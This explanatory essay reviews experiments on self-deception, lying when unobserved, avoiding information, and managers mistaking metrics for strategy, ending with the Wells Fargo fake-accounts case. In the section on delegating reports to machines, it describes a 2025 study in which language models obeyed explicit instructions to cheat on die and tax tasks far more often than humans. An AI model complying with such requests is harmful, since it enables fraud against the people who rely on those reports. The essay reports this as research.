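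A sign can still be informative after discounting. Prelec (2011), in *Decision Analysis from a Neo-Calvinist Point of View*, gives the example of a man who has given up smoking and wants one cigarette. Deep down he believes either that he will never smoke again or that he will always smoke, but he cannot tell which. Good news about this is worth 2 to him. The cigarette is worth 1 if he will stay off smoking and 3 if he won't. He therefore abstains in the first case and smokes in the second, so his choice tells him the truth even after he allows for his wish for good news.

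### Throwing the sherry

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, apply the model to what people say about themselves. They describe a doctoral student with nothing to show for some six years of work, who announced over drinks that she would finish her dissertation within the year. A friend laughed and said she never would, and she threw a glass of sherry in his face.

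On the face-value reading, her own announcement had convinced her. On the true reading, it gave her little comfort, but she had to keep making it because admitting "I won't finish" would have been entirely believable. Her remaining doubt would give her more reason to throw her drink than simple overoptimism would, and Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think such doubt may explain why people are so touchy about these claims.

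They tested the model on 85 Princeton students who could not read Korean. In the first phase, each student classified 100 Korean characters as either more "male-like" or more "female-like". The correct answer was whatever most people in an earlier group had chosen, and each correct answer earned 2 cents. Students also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and nobody told them which answers were right.

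In the second phase, the students saw the same characters in a new order. Before each one appeared, they had to guess whether it would be male-like or female-like, and they could be right only by chance. Once it appeared, they classified it again. Correct guesses and correct classifications earned 2 cents each. In one group, the three students with the most accurate classifications would also win $40. In the other, the $40 would go to the three with the most accurate guesses.

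A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a character that looked female could admit the mistake or decide that the character looked male after all. Deciding it looked male could not make the guess correct, because the answers were already fixed, and it would probably cost her 2 cents. But it let her go on thinking she was guessing well.

| Second classification | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
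|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the guess and the first classification | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| Agrees with the guess, reverses the first classification | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Contradicts the guess, reverses the first classification | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Contradicts the guess, keeps the first classification | 27.8% | 24.3% |

If students had reversed their classifications only because they were unsure, they should have done so about as often against the guess as in its favour. Reversals in favour of the guess were more common, by 6.6 percentage points when the bonus rewarded classifying and by 14.8 points when it rewarded guessing. In the group rewarded for guessing, students whose first classification conflicted with the guess chose the guess about half the time.

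The model predicts that the bonus will matter in this way. Let *c* be the value to a student of a correct classification, and *a* the value of a correct guess. If she is certain deep down that her guess was wrong, confirming it loses her *c*. On the true reading, confirming it every time leaves her belief in the guess at one half, whereas contradicting it would reduce that belief to zero. She therefore confirms it if λ × *a* × ½ > *c*, or λ > 2*c*/*a*. If the two are worth the same, λ must be above 2, but if a correct guess is worth four times as much as a correct classification, λ only has to be above ½.

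Mijović-Prelec and Prelec call the self-deception costly, though it cost little. Among the students who favoured their guesses most strongly, accuracy fell from 66.2 per cent in the first phase to 62.8 per cent in the second, which cost them about 7 cents over 100 characters. The drop in accuracy would have mattered more to those competing for the classification bonus.

The confidence ratings give some support to both readings. Students with a moderate bias became more confident after confirming a guess, as the face-value reading implies. The most biased students gained no confidence from confirming a guess and lost some when they contradicted one, like the student in the worked example who keeps her arm in the water out of fear. They confirmed about three-quarters of their guesses, and someone who knows she is guessing at random would not believe she had been right that often. This evidence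 is weaker than the evidence on payment, because Mijović-Prelec and Prelec inferred students' awareness from how often they confirmed their guesses, without measuring it, and because average confidence did not differ significantly between the groups.

The bias towards the guess also has simpler possible explanations. Someone who has just pressed the key for "male" may be more likely to see a male-like shape, whatever she wants to believe. The bonus for guessing could have strengthened this effect by keeping the guess in her mind. Some students may also have misunderstood the rules and thought that their own classification decided whether the guess was right. Paying students for guesses made by a computer would help test the first explanation, because they would still want the guess to be right but would not have chosen it.

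*The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* offers better evidence that people take their results at face value. People who had taken one test with the answers available then overestimated their scores on a second test, although they could see that it came without answers. They overestimated by less on a third test, and by the fourth the error was no longer statistically significant. People who had never had the answers made no such error. The first group knew how they had got their high score but still treated it partly as a sign of ability, and they corrected their estimates only after two disappointing results.

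### What the students knew

Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students who denied trying to change their result believed both that they had not tried and, at some level, that they had. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, accepts that these students tried and that most denied it sincerely, but he sees no need to suppose that they also believed they had tried. A student who wants good news and thinks that a longer immersion would provide it can hold on for that reason without noticing that this is why. Mele compares this with a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents to love her, but sincerely believes she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer.

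Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that bias alone does not easily explain this behavior. To hold on longer than she naturally would, a student must at some level register how long that is, so she is manufacturing evidence as well as misreading it. They add that a bias cannot fail in the way that self-deception sometimes does. The nine students who admitted trying were mostly pessimistic about their hearts, so they seem to have tried and failed to reassure themselves.

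The reply shows that some process in the student's mind must keep track of her natural limit, but not that this process is a belief. Mele makes a similar point about an experiment by Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim, in which people failed to recognise recordings of their own voices while their skin responded as if they had. The skin may react to a familiar voice before the person has formed any belief about whose it is. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* describes bodily signs of deception in people who had received uncertain feedback about their performance. It suggests that they were partly deceiving themselves, but the same objection applies to that suggestion.

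Unlike a gift, which is evidence of generosity only if the donor gave it freely, the time a student keeps her arm in cold water is evidence about her heart only if she isn't controlling it. Most people think they don't control their pain threshold, so a student can easily believe that the change in her time was involuntary.

Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014) built a theory on this uncertainty in *Effort denial in self-deception*. They propose that people divide their belief between two explanations of their actions, free choice and causes beyond their conscious control, and give more weight to whichever suits them. In their first experiment, women changed how much pain they tolerated when it was supposed to predict the future quality of their skin, but their ratings of their own effort indicated the opposite. The same pattern appeared when people searched for hidden pictures, believing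 that their performance was a sign of self-control.

These experiments test the same idea as the 1984 study with different tasks, so they support it but are not exact replications. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also cite Dhar and Wertenbroch's finding that people would pay relatively more for a healthy food when the alternatives included unhealthy ones, presumably because choosing an apple is evidence of self-control only if the shopper could have had a cookie.

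The main rival explanation is that expectations can change how much something hurts. Most students probably assumed their hearts were healthy. Those told that healthy hearts withstand cold may have expected the second immersion to be easier and therefore found it easier. If so, the students who denied trying were right, and they were not seeking good news. This cannot be the whole explanation, since nine students said they had tried. It also applies less easily to the hidden pictures, where nobody was in pain, although people who expect to do well at a search may look for longer.

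In *Self-deception predicts self-report and endurance of pain*, Jamner and Schwartz applied electric current to the forearms of 64 people who had completed a questionnaire meant to measure self-deception. High scorers tolerated an average of 9.4 milliamps and low scorers 5.2, although both groups could detect equally weak currents. The groups therefore seem to differ in how they judge or report pain, not in whether they feel the current. However, the high scorers may have been trying harder to impress the experimenter, because such scales also measure a wish to look good to others.

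A wish to appear healthy to the experimenter could also explain the cold-water results. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some students before the second immersion that a reliable scan had already shown their hearts to be healthy. These students would have nothing more to learn about their hearts from the water, so self-signalling predicts no shift in their tolerance. If the shift came from expectation, it should be at least as large as before. To check for a wish to impress, the researchers could tell half of these students that the experimenter had seen the scan and the other half that she had not.

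### Whether it can be rational to act for good news

The best-known case of acting for good news comes from religion. Calvinists believed that God had decided before their birth who would be saved, and that nothing they did could change it, yet they were famously strict. The sociologist Max Weber explained that good works could not earn salvation but were indispensable as a sign of it. In a 1985 article described by the Stanford University News Service, Tversky and Quattrone argued that a Calvinist may have a stronger motive to avoid sin than a Catholic, because a Catholic can make up for a sin or confess it, whereas for a Calvinist a single sin is evidence of damnation.

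Bovens, in *A Response to Prelec*, accepts diagnostic utility as a description of how people behave but denies that it gives them a good reason to act. He distinguishes observing something from bringing it about. In California it mostly rains in winter, and people mostly run their sprinklers in summer. Suppose a bush has a 5/6 chance of flowering with rain alone, a 1/6 chance with a sprinkler alone, and is certain to flower with both. Someone who sees a sprinkler running can infer that it is probably summer, when the bush's chance is about 1/6. If the sprinkler is off, it is probably winter and the chance is about 5/6. A running sprinkler is therefore bad news about the bush. But turning it on raises the chance by 1/6 in either season, so a gardener who leaves it off to get good news makes his bush less likely to flower.

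In Bovens's simple version of the case, the Calvinist is in the same position. A pleasant sin is bad news about whether God has chosen him, but it doesn't affect God's choice, so by this reasoning he should enjoy it. Likewise, the student should take her arm out when it hurts, because keeping it in won't change her heart.

Bovens notes that this is how causal decision theorists, who judge an act only by what it brings about, answer Newcomb's problem. A person may take only a closed box, or also take an open box containing a small sum. A very reliable predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Taking only the closed box is good news about its contents but cannot change them, so Bovens would take both.

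People who favour taking one box answer that those who do so usually end up richer. This answer is less persuasive in the cold-water test, because the predictor is supposed to remain reliable even if people choose with his prediction in mind, whereas a student who deliberately keeps an arm in the water longer weakens the link between endurance and a healthy heart.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec warn against equating their model with evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by how good the outcomes would probably be, given that the person has done it. Unlike that theory, self-signalling includes a person's hidden trait in the formula for her choice, through ordinary utility. This is why the smoker in Prelec's example can smoke even though smoking is bad news.

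Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a philosopher who organised a Stanford colloquium on the subject, defended the volunteers in the cold-water experiment. He argued that providing evidence of one's salvation is a second form of rationality, as valid as planning for future benefits, especially when people cannot know what will cause the outcome they care about. His argument is more plausible for the Calvinist, who has nothing else to try, than for a student who could ask a doctor to examine her heart.

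Bovens allows that it can be sensible to act for the sake of a good sign when the act also has real effects. One cigarette may weaken a person's resolve and make the next more likely. A Calvinist who cannot help drawing conclusions from his behaviour may lose his peace of mind after one sin, and peace of mind is worth having. By the same argument, a student who cannot help treating a short immersion as bad news has some reason to keep her arm in the water. She might sleep better afterwards, but if the test had been real, false reassurance could have led her to put off seeing a doctor.

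## Reporting one's own score when nobody can check

The students in the cold-water test had to put up with pain to improve their result, but people filling in a tax return or a timesheet can often improve theirs by writing down a different number. When nobody can catch them, some people lie whenever it pays, as economists long assumed everyone would. Many others tell the truth or stop short of the most profitable lie, perhaps because of what they want to believe about themselves.

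### A die that only one person sees

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and type in the result. A student who reported a number from 1 to 5 received that many Swiss francs, each worth about 80 US cents, and a student who reported a 6 received nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room. They also told students to roll again, supposedly to check the die, so nobody could tell the first roll from the number left showing on the desk.

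Nobody could identify a liar, but the researchers knew that an honest group rolling a fair die would report each of the six payoffs about 16.7 per cent of the time. The 389 students taking part for the first time reported the following.

| Payoff reported, in francs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

A student who reported 0 had presumably rolled a 6 and admitted it. Only one in six honest students would roll a 6, so the share of honest students is about six times 6.4 per cent, or 39 per cent. The share who would always claim the maximum comes from the surplus of 5s:

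(35.0 − 16.7) × 6/5 ≈ 22 per cent

The factor of 6/5 accounts for the students who would have lied but happened to roll a 5. Both figures are upper limits. The surplus of 4s also shows that at least roughly one student in ten claimed a 4 without having rolled it, which paid a franc less than claiming a 5.

One reason to claim a 4 is that it looks less suspicious than a 5. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 newcomers to guess what others had reported, they guessed on average that 28 per cent had claimed a 5 and 17 per cent a 4. Honest reporting would produce about 17 per cent for each number. Another reason is that people don't want to seem greedy. The researchers let 34 students choose a payoff without rolling a die, so they had nothing to lie about, and five still took less than the full 5 francs.

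Either reason could concern how the experimenter sees the student or how the student sees himself. To distinguish between these, the researchers gave some students an envelope of coins and told them to take what they had earned and drop the rest in a box at the door, so nobody could tell who had taken how much. Students who cared only about the experimenter's opinion of them no longer had a reason to settle for 4 francs, yet 24 per cent still took 4, compared with 29 per cent when the experimenter could trace the envelopes. The difference could easily be chance. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that students wanted to keep a favourable view of themselves, but acknowledge that some may have cared how the whole group looked.

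Honesty also fell with experience. Among 111 students who took part twice, the share reporting 4 or 5 rose from 52 to 77 per cent. They may have become surer that nobody was checking, or come to see the lie as normal.

### How much of the possible gain people take

Many researchers copied the task, often with coins or numbered chips in place of dice. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 such studies, with 44,390 people in 47 countries. They put every result on a scale where 0 is the average an honest group would earn and 1 is the average if everyone claimed the maximum. The average result was 0.234, so people gained just under a quarter of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a top payment of $1, an honest group would average 50 cents each, and real groups averaged 62 cents.

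This average does not show how many people lied. A group in which 23 per cent claim the maximum and the rest are honest has about the same average as a group in which nearly everyone cheats a little. But the distribution of reports shows that some people lied without claiming the maximum. In dice experiments around the world, as in Zurich, people reported the second-highest payoff more often than chance would predict.

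Larger rewards made hardly any difference, even though the maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50. The $50 comes from *Incentives and cheating*, in which Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy paid people $1, $5, $20 or $50 for reporting a 5. In another version, people thought of a number before rolling and then said whether it had come up. Higher stakes did increase lying in that version, where no observer could expose a lie even in principle. So some people in the ordinary die task may be honest because they are not quite convinced that nobody is watching.

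The pooled studies also contradict the Zurich finding that experienced participants claim more. Abeler and colleagues found that people who reported repeatedly, up to 50 times in some studies, made lower claims on average. People who report many times in one session may hesitate to claim an unbroken run of luck. The Zurich students did not have this concern because they came back months later for a single roll.

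### A cost of lying and a wish to look honest

The simplest explanation for this restraint is that lying feels bad. Suppose it feels equally bad to everyone, however large the lie. Anyone who lies should then claim the maximum score, so this discomfort alone cannot explain partial lies. A wish to look honest can, because some false claims attract more suspicion than others.

Abeler and colleagues combine the two motives in a small model. A die pays its face value, from 1 to 6, and a person chooses the report *r* that maximises

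r − 3 (if the report is false) − θ × (share of liars among people who report r)

The 3 is a fixed amount subtracted for lying, and θ is how much a person minds looking like a liar, which varies evenly from 0 to 12 across people. The share of liars depends on what everyone else does. When everyone chooses as well as they can, about 37 per cent of those who report a 6 are lying, as are 15 per cent of those who report a 5, and nobody lies to report a lower number. The table shows what four people who all rolled a 1 would gain from each report.

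| Concern about looking honest, θ | Reports 1 truthfully | Claims 5 | Claims 6 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | Claim 6 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 2.26 | Claim 6 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.78 | Claim 5 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.70 | Tell the truth |

The person with average concern tells the partial lie. Claiming a 4 would attract no suspicion, but it would leave her with only 1 after the cost of lying, the same as telling the truth. The model predicts that 7 per cent of the whole population report a 1, 20 per cent a 5 and 27 per cent a 6, which is close to the pooled data. If people faced only the fixed cost, nobody would report a 1 or a 2, and half would report a 6.

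A good fit to the pooled data is weak evidence for any one model, because other models fit the data too. One of them assumes that people don't care about their reputation and only dislike lying, by a fixed amount plus an amount that grows with the size of the lie. Abeler and colleagues therefore ran new experiments with about 1,600 students to test predictions on which the models differ.

In one experiment, students drew a chip from an envelope in private and received £4 or £10, according to the number they reported. For some students 10 per cent of the chips were worth £10, and for others 60 per cent were. If only their own dislike of lying held students back, those who drew £4 should have lied equally often in both groups. But a £10 claim looks much more suspicious when £10 chips are rare. About 39 per cent of students who drew £4 lied when few chips were worth £10, and 67 per cent did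 when most were. Even so, roughly 78 per cent of the £10 claims in the first group were false, compared with 31 per cent in the second, so a £10 claim was much weaker evidence of lying in the second group.

In another experiment, students reported less when a computer made the draw and recorded it than when they drew a chip themselves. They took coins from an envelope at an unassigned desk, so the record could reveal a lie but not who had told it. A dislike of lying in itself would not predict this difference either. In a further experiment, researchers led some students to expect more lying from others. These students estimated on average that 62 per cent of people had claimed £10, compared with 41 per cent in the other group, but they claimed £10 no more often themselves. This is evidence against the idea that people lie because they think everyone does, though the experiment was too small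 to detect a modest effect.

Only two of the models that Abeler and colleagues considered passed all the tests. In both, people dislike lying. In one, they also care how likely they are to look like liars, and in the other, they also want to seem like the sort of person who finds lying hard.

A more mundane explanation for the two main results could be that students redraw. A student who draws a £4 chip can put it back and draw again. If most chips are worth £10, she will probably get one on the second try, and she can then report a number she really did draw. She would be protecting her own opinion of her honesty more than her reputation. She would not have this excuse if a computer made a single draw for her. Researchers could test how much redrawing contributes to the results by using an envelope that releases only one chip.

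### Cheating as far as self-image allows

In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published the best-known version of the self-image explanation, which they called self-concept maintenance. People want money but also want to think of themselves as honest, so they cheat only up to the point where they would have to change their opinion of themselves. A small lie is easier to explain away than a large one, for example as rounding up or making up for bad luck.

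The main task was a sheet of number puzzles. Participants solved as many as they could in a few minutes, received the correct answers, and reported how many they had got right. Some destroyed their sheets before reporting, so nobody could check. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi report that people who could cheat claimed about 10 per cent more correct answers on average than those who could not, and that none of them claimed to have solved every puzzle. The size of the stakes made little difference.

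The theory predicts this pattern, but a fear of looking ridiculous would also stop people from claiming a perfect score. A more specific prediction was that reminding people of their moral standards would make a small lie harder to excuse. In one experiment, Mazar and her colleagues asked some students to write down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember and others to list ten books they had read at school. Among students who could cheat, those who had tried to recall the commandments claimed 1.45 fewer correct answers than those who had listed books.

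In 2018 Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a replication by 25 laboratories that had agreed on the procedure and analysis in advance. The main analysis covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 people. Students who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 *more* correct answers than those who recalled books, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.31, which rules out an effect close to the original one.

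In 2012 Lisa Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman reported a related finding, that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. Governments and companies took an interest, since moving a signature costs nothing. In 2020 the same researchers, with others, reported that they could not reproduce the effect in larger experiments. In 2021 the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated data in the 2012 paper's field experiment on the mileage customers declared to a car insurer, and the journal retracted the paper. Ariely, who had obtained the insurance data, denied fabricating them.

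The failures remove the best evidence that a reminder of one's standards reduces cheating. They don't affect the finding that people cheat less than they could, which rests on the 90 studies of dice, coins and chips, not on the puzzle experiments. It is harder to say whether self-image sets the limit. The Zurich envelopes support that explanation, because partial lying continued when nobody could trace it. The experiment in which a computer recorded the draw also supports it. About 40 per cent of the students who lied claimed less than the maximum, although the computer exposed small lies as surely as large ones. A wish to look credible to the experimenter can't explain that, but self-image could, since a student who adds £2 to her payment may well think better of herself than one who adds £8. Some of them, however, may simply have felt that it was wrong to take more of the researchers' money.

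### Choosing not to know

People can sometimes protect their good opinion of themselves without lying, by avoiding a fact that would damage it. In an experiment that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published in 2007, people played a simple game in which they could choose not to know how their decisions affected someone else. One player chose between two payments, and a second, anonymous player had no say.

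In the basic version, option A gives the chooser $6 and the other player $1, while option B gives each of them $5. Fourteen of 19 choosers, or 74 per cent, gave up a dollar and took B.

In the other version, the chooser still earned $6 from A and $5 from B, but she did not know what the other player would get. His payments were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, so that A gave him $5 and B gave him $1. She could find out by clicking a button, at no cost. A chooser who wanted to be fair should have clicked, since she could then take B if the two players' interests conflicted and A if they did not. Fourteen of the 32 choosers, or 44 per cent, did not click. Among the 16 whose hidden payments matched the basic game, only six chose B.

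Those 16 choosers faced the same payoffs, for themselves and the other player, as the 19 in the basic game, but they could take $6 without knowing that they were taking $4 from someone. This suggests that much of the generosity in the basic game came from reluctance to be plainly selfish rather than from concern for the other player. But the groups were small, and someone who didn't press the button may have been in a hurry.

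A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu, Ivan Soraperra and colleagues combined later versions of the game, with 6,531 participants. It strengthens the evidence for the result, though the effect is somewhat smaller. About 40 per cent of people avoided the information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it. If all those who avoided it would have been selfish anyway, generous choices would have been equally common in both cases, so some of them must have avoided information that would have made them generous.

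The meta-analysis also found that people who chose to look were about 7 percentage points more generous than people who received the information without asking. One would expect this if some people who are generous when informed would rather not be informed, but also if inattentive people both skip the button and think less about the other player. The difference therefore does not prove that people look away to protect their self-image.

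### Stopping while the news is good

People can also avoid information about their own ability. Koszegi (2000), in *Essays in Behavioral Economics*, models someone who gets pleasure from believing that she is good enough for an ambitious task, whether or not she ever attempts it. This pleasure resembles diagnostic utility, but she never tries to fake a result, and she draws the correct conclusion from everything she learns, so she can only choose when to stop learning.

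That is enough to make a group overconfident. Suppose 27 of 54 people have a talent. Talented people pass a test for it two times out of three, and untalented people pass one time out of three. Each person may take the test up to three times, but stops as soon as they have good reason to think they are talented.

On the first test 27 people pass and stop, each correctly believing that she has a two-thirds chance of being talented. The other 27 try again, and 12 of them pass, which only brings them back to even odds. Six of these 12 pass the third test and also reach two-thirds. Those who failed twice cannot reach it even by passing the third test. In the end 33 of the 54 people, or 61 per cent, think they are probably talented. If everyone had taken all three tests, the number would have been 27. Nobody has made a mistake, and 22 of the 33 really are talented. But some of the people who stopped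 early would have failed the later tests and changed their minds.

In Koszegi's model, people also avoid tasks that reveal their ability. A woman who is fairly sure she would be a good investor may keep her money in a bank account, because picking shares could prove her wrong. She acts too cautiously even though she is overconfident about her ability. Once she has tried and lost, she may instead hold on to bad shares in the hope of redeeming herself. An employer who judges staff by who volunteers for difficult projects would therefore overlook some capable people, and those who stay longest on a failing project may be trying to repair their opinion of themselves.

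Surveys find that people rate themselves highly. In one that Koszegi cites, the average General Electric employee placed himself at the 77th percentile of colleagues in similar jobs, and only two of about a hundred put themselves below average. This fits his model, but people could also overrate themselves because they misremember their results or define good work as whatever they do well. Koszegi grants that psychologists had not directly tested his assumption that people value high opinions of themselves for their own sake. To test it directly, researchers could give people good or bad news about their ability, offer them a free and accurate report on it, and see whether those with good news turned the report down more often.

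### Letting a machine make the report

Delegating a task is another way to avoid knowing about dishonesty. A manager who tells his sales team to hit a target, and does not ask how, can benefit from dishonesty that he never ordered. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested what happens when the subordinate is a computer program, in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. The results below come from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

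Participants earned more for higher die rolls, as in the Zurich study. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a program report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants could instruct it.

| Who reports, and on what instruction | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program, following a rule for each number rolled | about 75% |
| A program trained on data the participant chose from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player | about half |
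| A program given a goal on a seven-point scale from accuracy to profit | 12–16% |

Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the program to report a 6 when the die shows a 1, while someone who sets a goal only has to move a slider towards profit. People cheated more when the instruction was vaguer, as we would expect if they cheat only as far as they can excuse it to themselves. Between a third and a half of those who cheated by setting a goal cheated as much as possible, so the vague instruction encouraged large lies as well as small ones.

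However, the slider may exaggerate the dishonesty. A participant could reasonably think that any setting the researchers provided was allowed, or that a program set somewhat towards profit would still report the rolls truthfully. The researchers could test this by showing some participants what the program would report at each setting. If self-image explains the extra cheating, most of them should move the slider back towards accuracy. The 95 per cent is also much higher than the Zurich estimate of honesty, perhaps because the researchers could compare these participants' reports with the rolls.

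In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, either for a language model or for another person. The researchers found only some evidence that people asked for more dishonesty from a machine than from a person. Much of the temptation may therefore come from having someone else make the report, whether human or machine.

The larger difference was that the models obeyed instructions to cheat more often than people did. When plainly told to cheat for the maximum in the die task, human agents complied 42 per cent of the time and GPT-4 93 per cent. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The human agents could earn a bonus for following the instruction, so many gave up money rather than tell a lie that would mainly have benefited someone else. The researchers think the models complied more because cheating does not burden them morally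 as it does people. Newer models may refuse more often than those in the study, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3. General encouragement to behave ethically did little to stop the models. The most effective safeguard was a line in the user's prompt forbidding cheating in that specific task, but a user who wants the model to cheat has no reason to add it.

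## Managers who mistake the measure for the strategy

Managers can favour a number over what it stands for without lying, or even noticing that the two conflict. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this surrogation in *Lost in Translation*. People who surrogate lose sight of the difference between a measure and what it represents, and treat the measure as the goal. The name goes back to the accounting theorist Yuji Ijiri, who used "surrogates" for things that convey information about the state of something else.

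A hotel manager who wants satisfied guests, for example, may watch the average score on a survey. With £10,000 to spend, she could replace the worst mattresses, or have the receptionists hand out chocolates and ask for top marks. The second option raises the score whatever her reason for choosing it. She has surrogated if she chooses it because she takes a higher score to mean happier guests, but she is knowingly manipulating the measure if she chooses it for her bonus and expects the guests to sleep as badly as before.

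### Choosing for the score

In two experiments by Choi and colleagues, participants played managers who had to make decisions that served a company's strategy. Some were paid based on a single measure of the strategy, and others based on several. Those paid on a single measure were the most likely to choose as if the measure were the strategy, even when raising it worked against the strategy.

Choi and colleagues explain this by attribute substitution, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Managers may answer "Which option will raise the score?" instead of the harder question, "Which option will please our guests?" When pay depends on several measures, managers have no single figure to use as the answer.

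Choi and colleagues found that participants still favoured the measure after the incentive had ended, and also when favouring it lost them money. Self-interest can explain why people paid to raise a number do so, whatever they believe, but it cannot explain these results. Habit might, because someone who has just made several decisions by looking at one column of figures may keep looking at it without believing that it is the strategy.

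Experiments without such a check are much harder to interpret. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 online workers to play the manager of a city's water plant and choose one of nine cheaper ways to treat the water. All nine met the safety standard but could lower water quality. Half the participants received a fixed sum worth $5, and the rest received a fifth of the savings, in an experimental currency. On a scale from 1 to 9, those on fixed pay chose 4.56 on average and those with a share of the savings 6.98, a difference of about one standard deviation. Akinyele counts this as surrogation. But the higher choices also paid these participants more, so someone who understood the risk to the water and wanted the money would have chosen the same way.

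Pay may not be necessary for surrogation. The experiment in *Surrogation* found that managers surrogated when they merely had a measure, with no compensation attached. The experiment also supports the view that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the strategy apart. In a later brain-imaging experiment, people who took longer over such choices surrogated less, which fits the idea of a mental shortcut, although slower participants may have been more careful in other ways too.

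Knowing manipulation can also turn into surrogation. In 2019 Jeremiah Bentley reported that people paid on one measure first distorted their decisions to raise it, then changed their beliefs about how much it contributed to the outcome. The shift was larger among people who like to be consistent. Bentley attributes it to the same discomfort that Festinger used to explain the peg-turning experiment. When participants could explain their decisions in writing, they distorted them less and surrogated less. If he is right, a manager may knowingly game a score and sincerely defend it a few years later, so asking about her motives then will not reveal how the practice began.

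### What seems to reduce surrogation

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, tested whether managers surrogate less if they help to set the strategy. Managers who chose the strategy did surrogate less, but those who only deliberated about it did not. This suggests that companies won't reduce surrogation by consulting managers at length about a decision already made. Choi and colleagues call involvement in the choice both necessary and sufficient to mitigate surrogation, which is a strong claim because other experiments have reduced it by other means.

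One of those means is a measurement system with some flexibility. In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), Mandy Cheng, Linda Chang and Kelly Wang found that flexibility reduced surrogation in new-product decisions when the business environment was changing quickly. A likely reason is that people less easily mistake a measure for the strategy once they have seen the measure revised.

Evidence from real companies is thinner but suggests that managers do not always mistake the measure for the strategy. FM magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics* describes recent case studies of two medical-device businesses. Managers there had to reconcile targets for cost, quality and service, and they used company values to remember what the targets were for. Two cases cannot show how common this is, and having several competing targets may also have helped, as it did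 in the 2012 experiments.

Some executives want their staff to surrogate. Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton interviewed 27 managers and concluded that senior managers designed dashboards, the screens that display key figures, so that those below them would treat the figures as the strategy. This can be sensible, because a warehouse supervisor who concentrates on the share of orders that leave on time may serve customers better than one who thinks about what service means, as long as someone else checks that the figure still reflects good service.

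Attention to a measure is also useful when the measure is close to the company's goal. *Information, Incentives, and Attention*, by Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang, reports a field experiment in a large retail chain. Store managers received information about a profit metric, pay based on it, both or neither. Information and pay each raised profits significantly. The researchers did not find that the two worked better together, although standard theory suggests they should, since a manager with a bonus can make more use of the information. They suggest that both worked partly by directing managers' attention to profit. The same focus could do harm in a hotel that measured only its survey score.

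### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, said it wanted long-term relationships with its customers. It measured those relationships by its success at cross-selling, counting the products each household held, and its slogan was "eight is great". Branch employees had demanding sales targets, and their pay and often their jobs depended on meeting them.

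In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Wells Fargo $100 million, and penalties from two other authorities brought the total to $185 million. The bureau's order cites the bank's own analysis, which found that employees had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. The bank had dismissed roughly 5,300 employees for such practices since 2011. In 2017 a review of a longer period raised the number of potentially unauthorised accounts to about 3.5 million. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle investigations by the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and admitted that it had collected millions of dollars in fees through these practices.

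The reviewers called the accounts "potentially" unauthorized because they inferred a lack of consent from patterns such as accounts that nobody used. Some of those customers may have agreed to an account and forgotten about it. Either way, the cross-selling figure was a poor guide to customer relationships, since an unused account raised it as much as one that a family relied on.

In a 2019 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Michael Harris and Bill Tayler presented the bank as a case of surrogation, in which managers let the cross-selling figure replace the relationships it stood for. That explanation is hard to believe for the employees who opened the accounts. Someone who invents an email address for a customer to keep him from hearing about his new credit card has not confused the card with a relationship. People within the bank called these practices "gaming", which suggests they knew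 the figure was being manipulated.

Senior managers are more likely to have mistaken the measure for the strategy, since they presented cross-selling to investors as evidence that customers trusted the bank. But they also had money and careers at stake, and according to the 2020 settlement, some of them had known about the gaming for years. The bank's investigation report, as quoted in CUSO Magazine's *The Monster Lurking in Your Data* (2021), blames aggressive sales management and "the distortion of the Community Bank's sales culture and performance management system". The report is describing pressure, which would produce false accounts even if no one had lost sight of the strategy.

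The same investigation found that allegations of misconduct declined after the bank began to lower its sales goals. The decline supports the claim that the targets caused much of the fraud, but it is weak evidence of what employees believed. Employees who would not cheat were also more likely to miss their targets and leave, so the workforce could have become less honest even if no one changed their mind.

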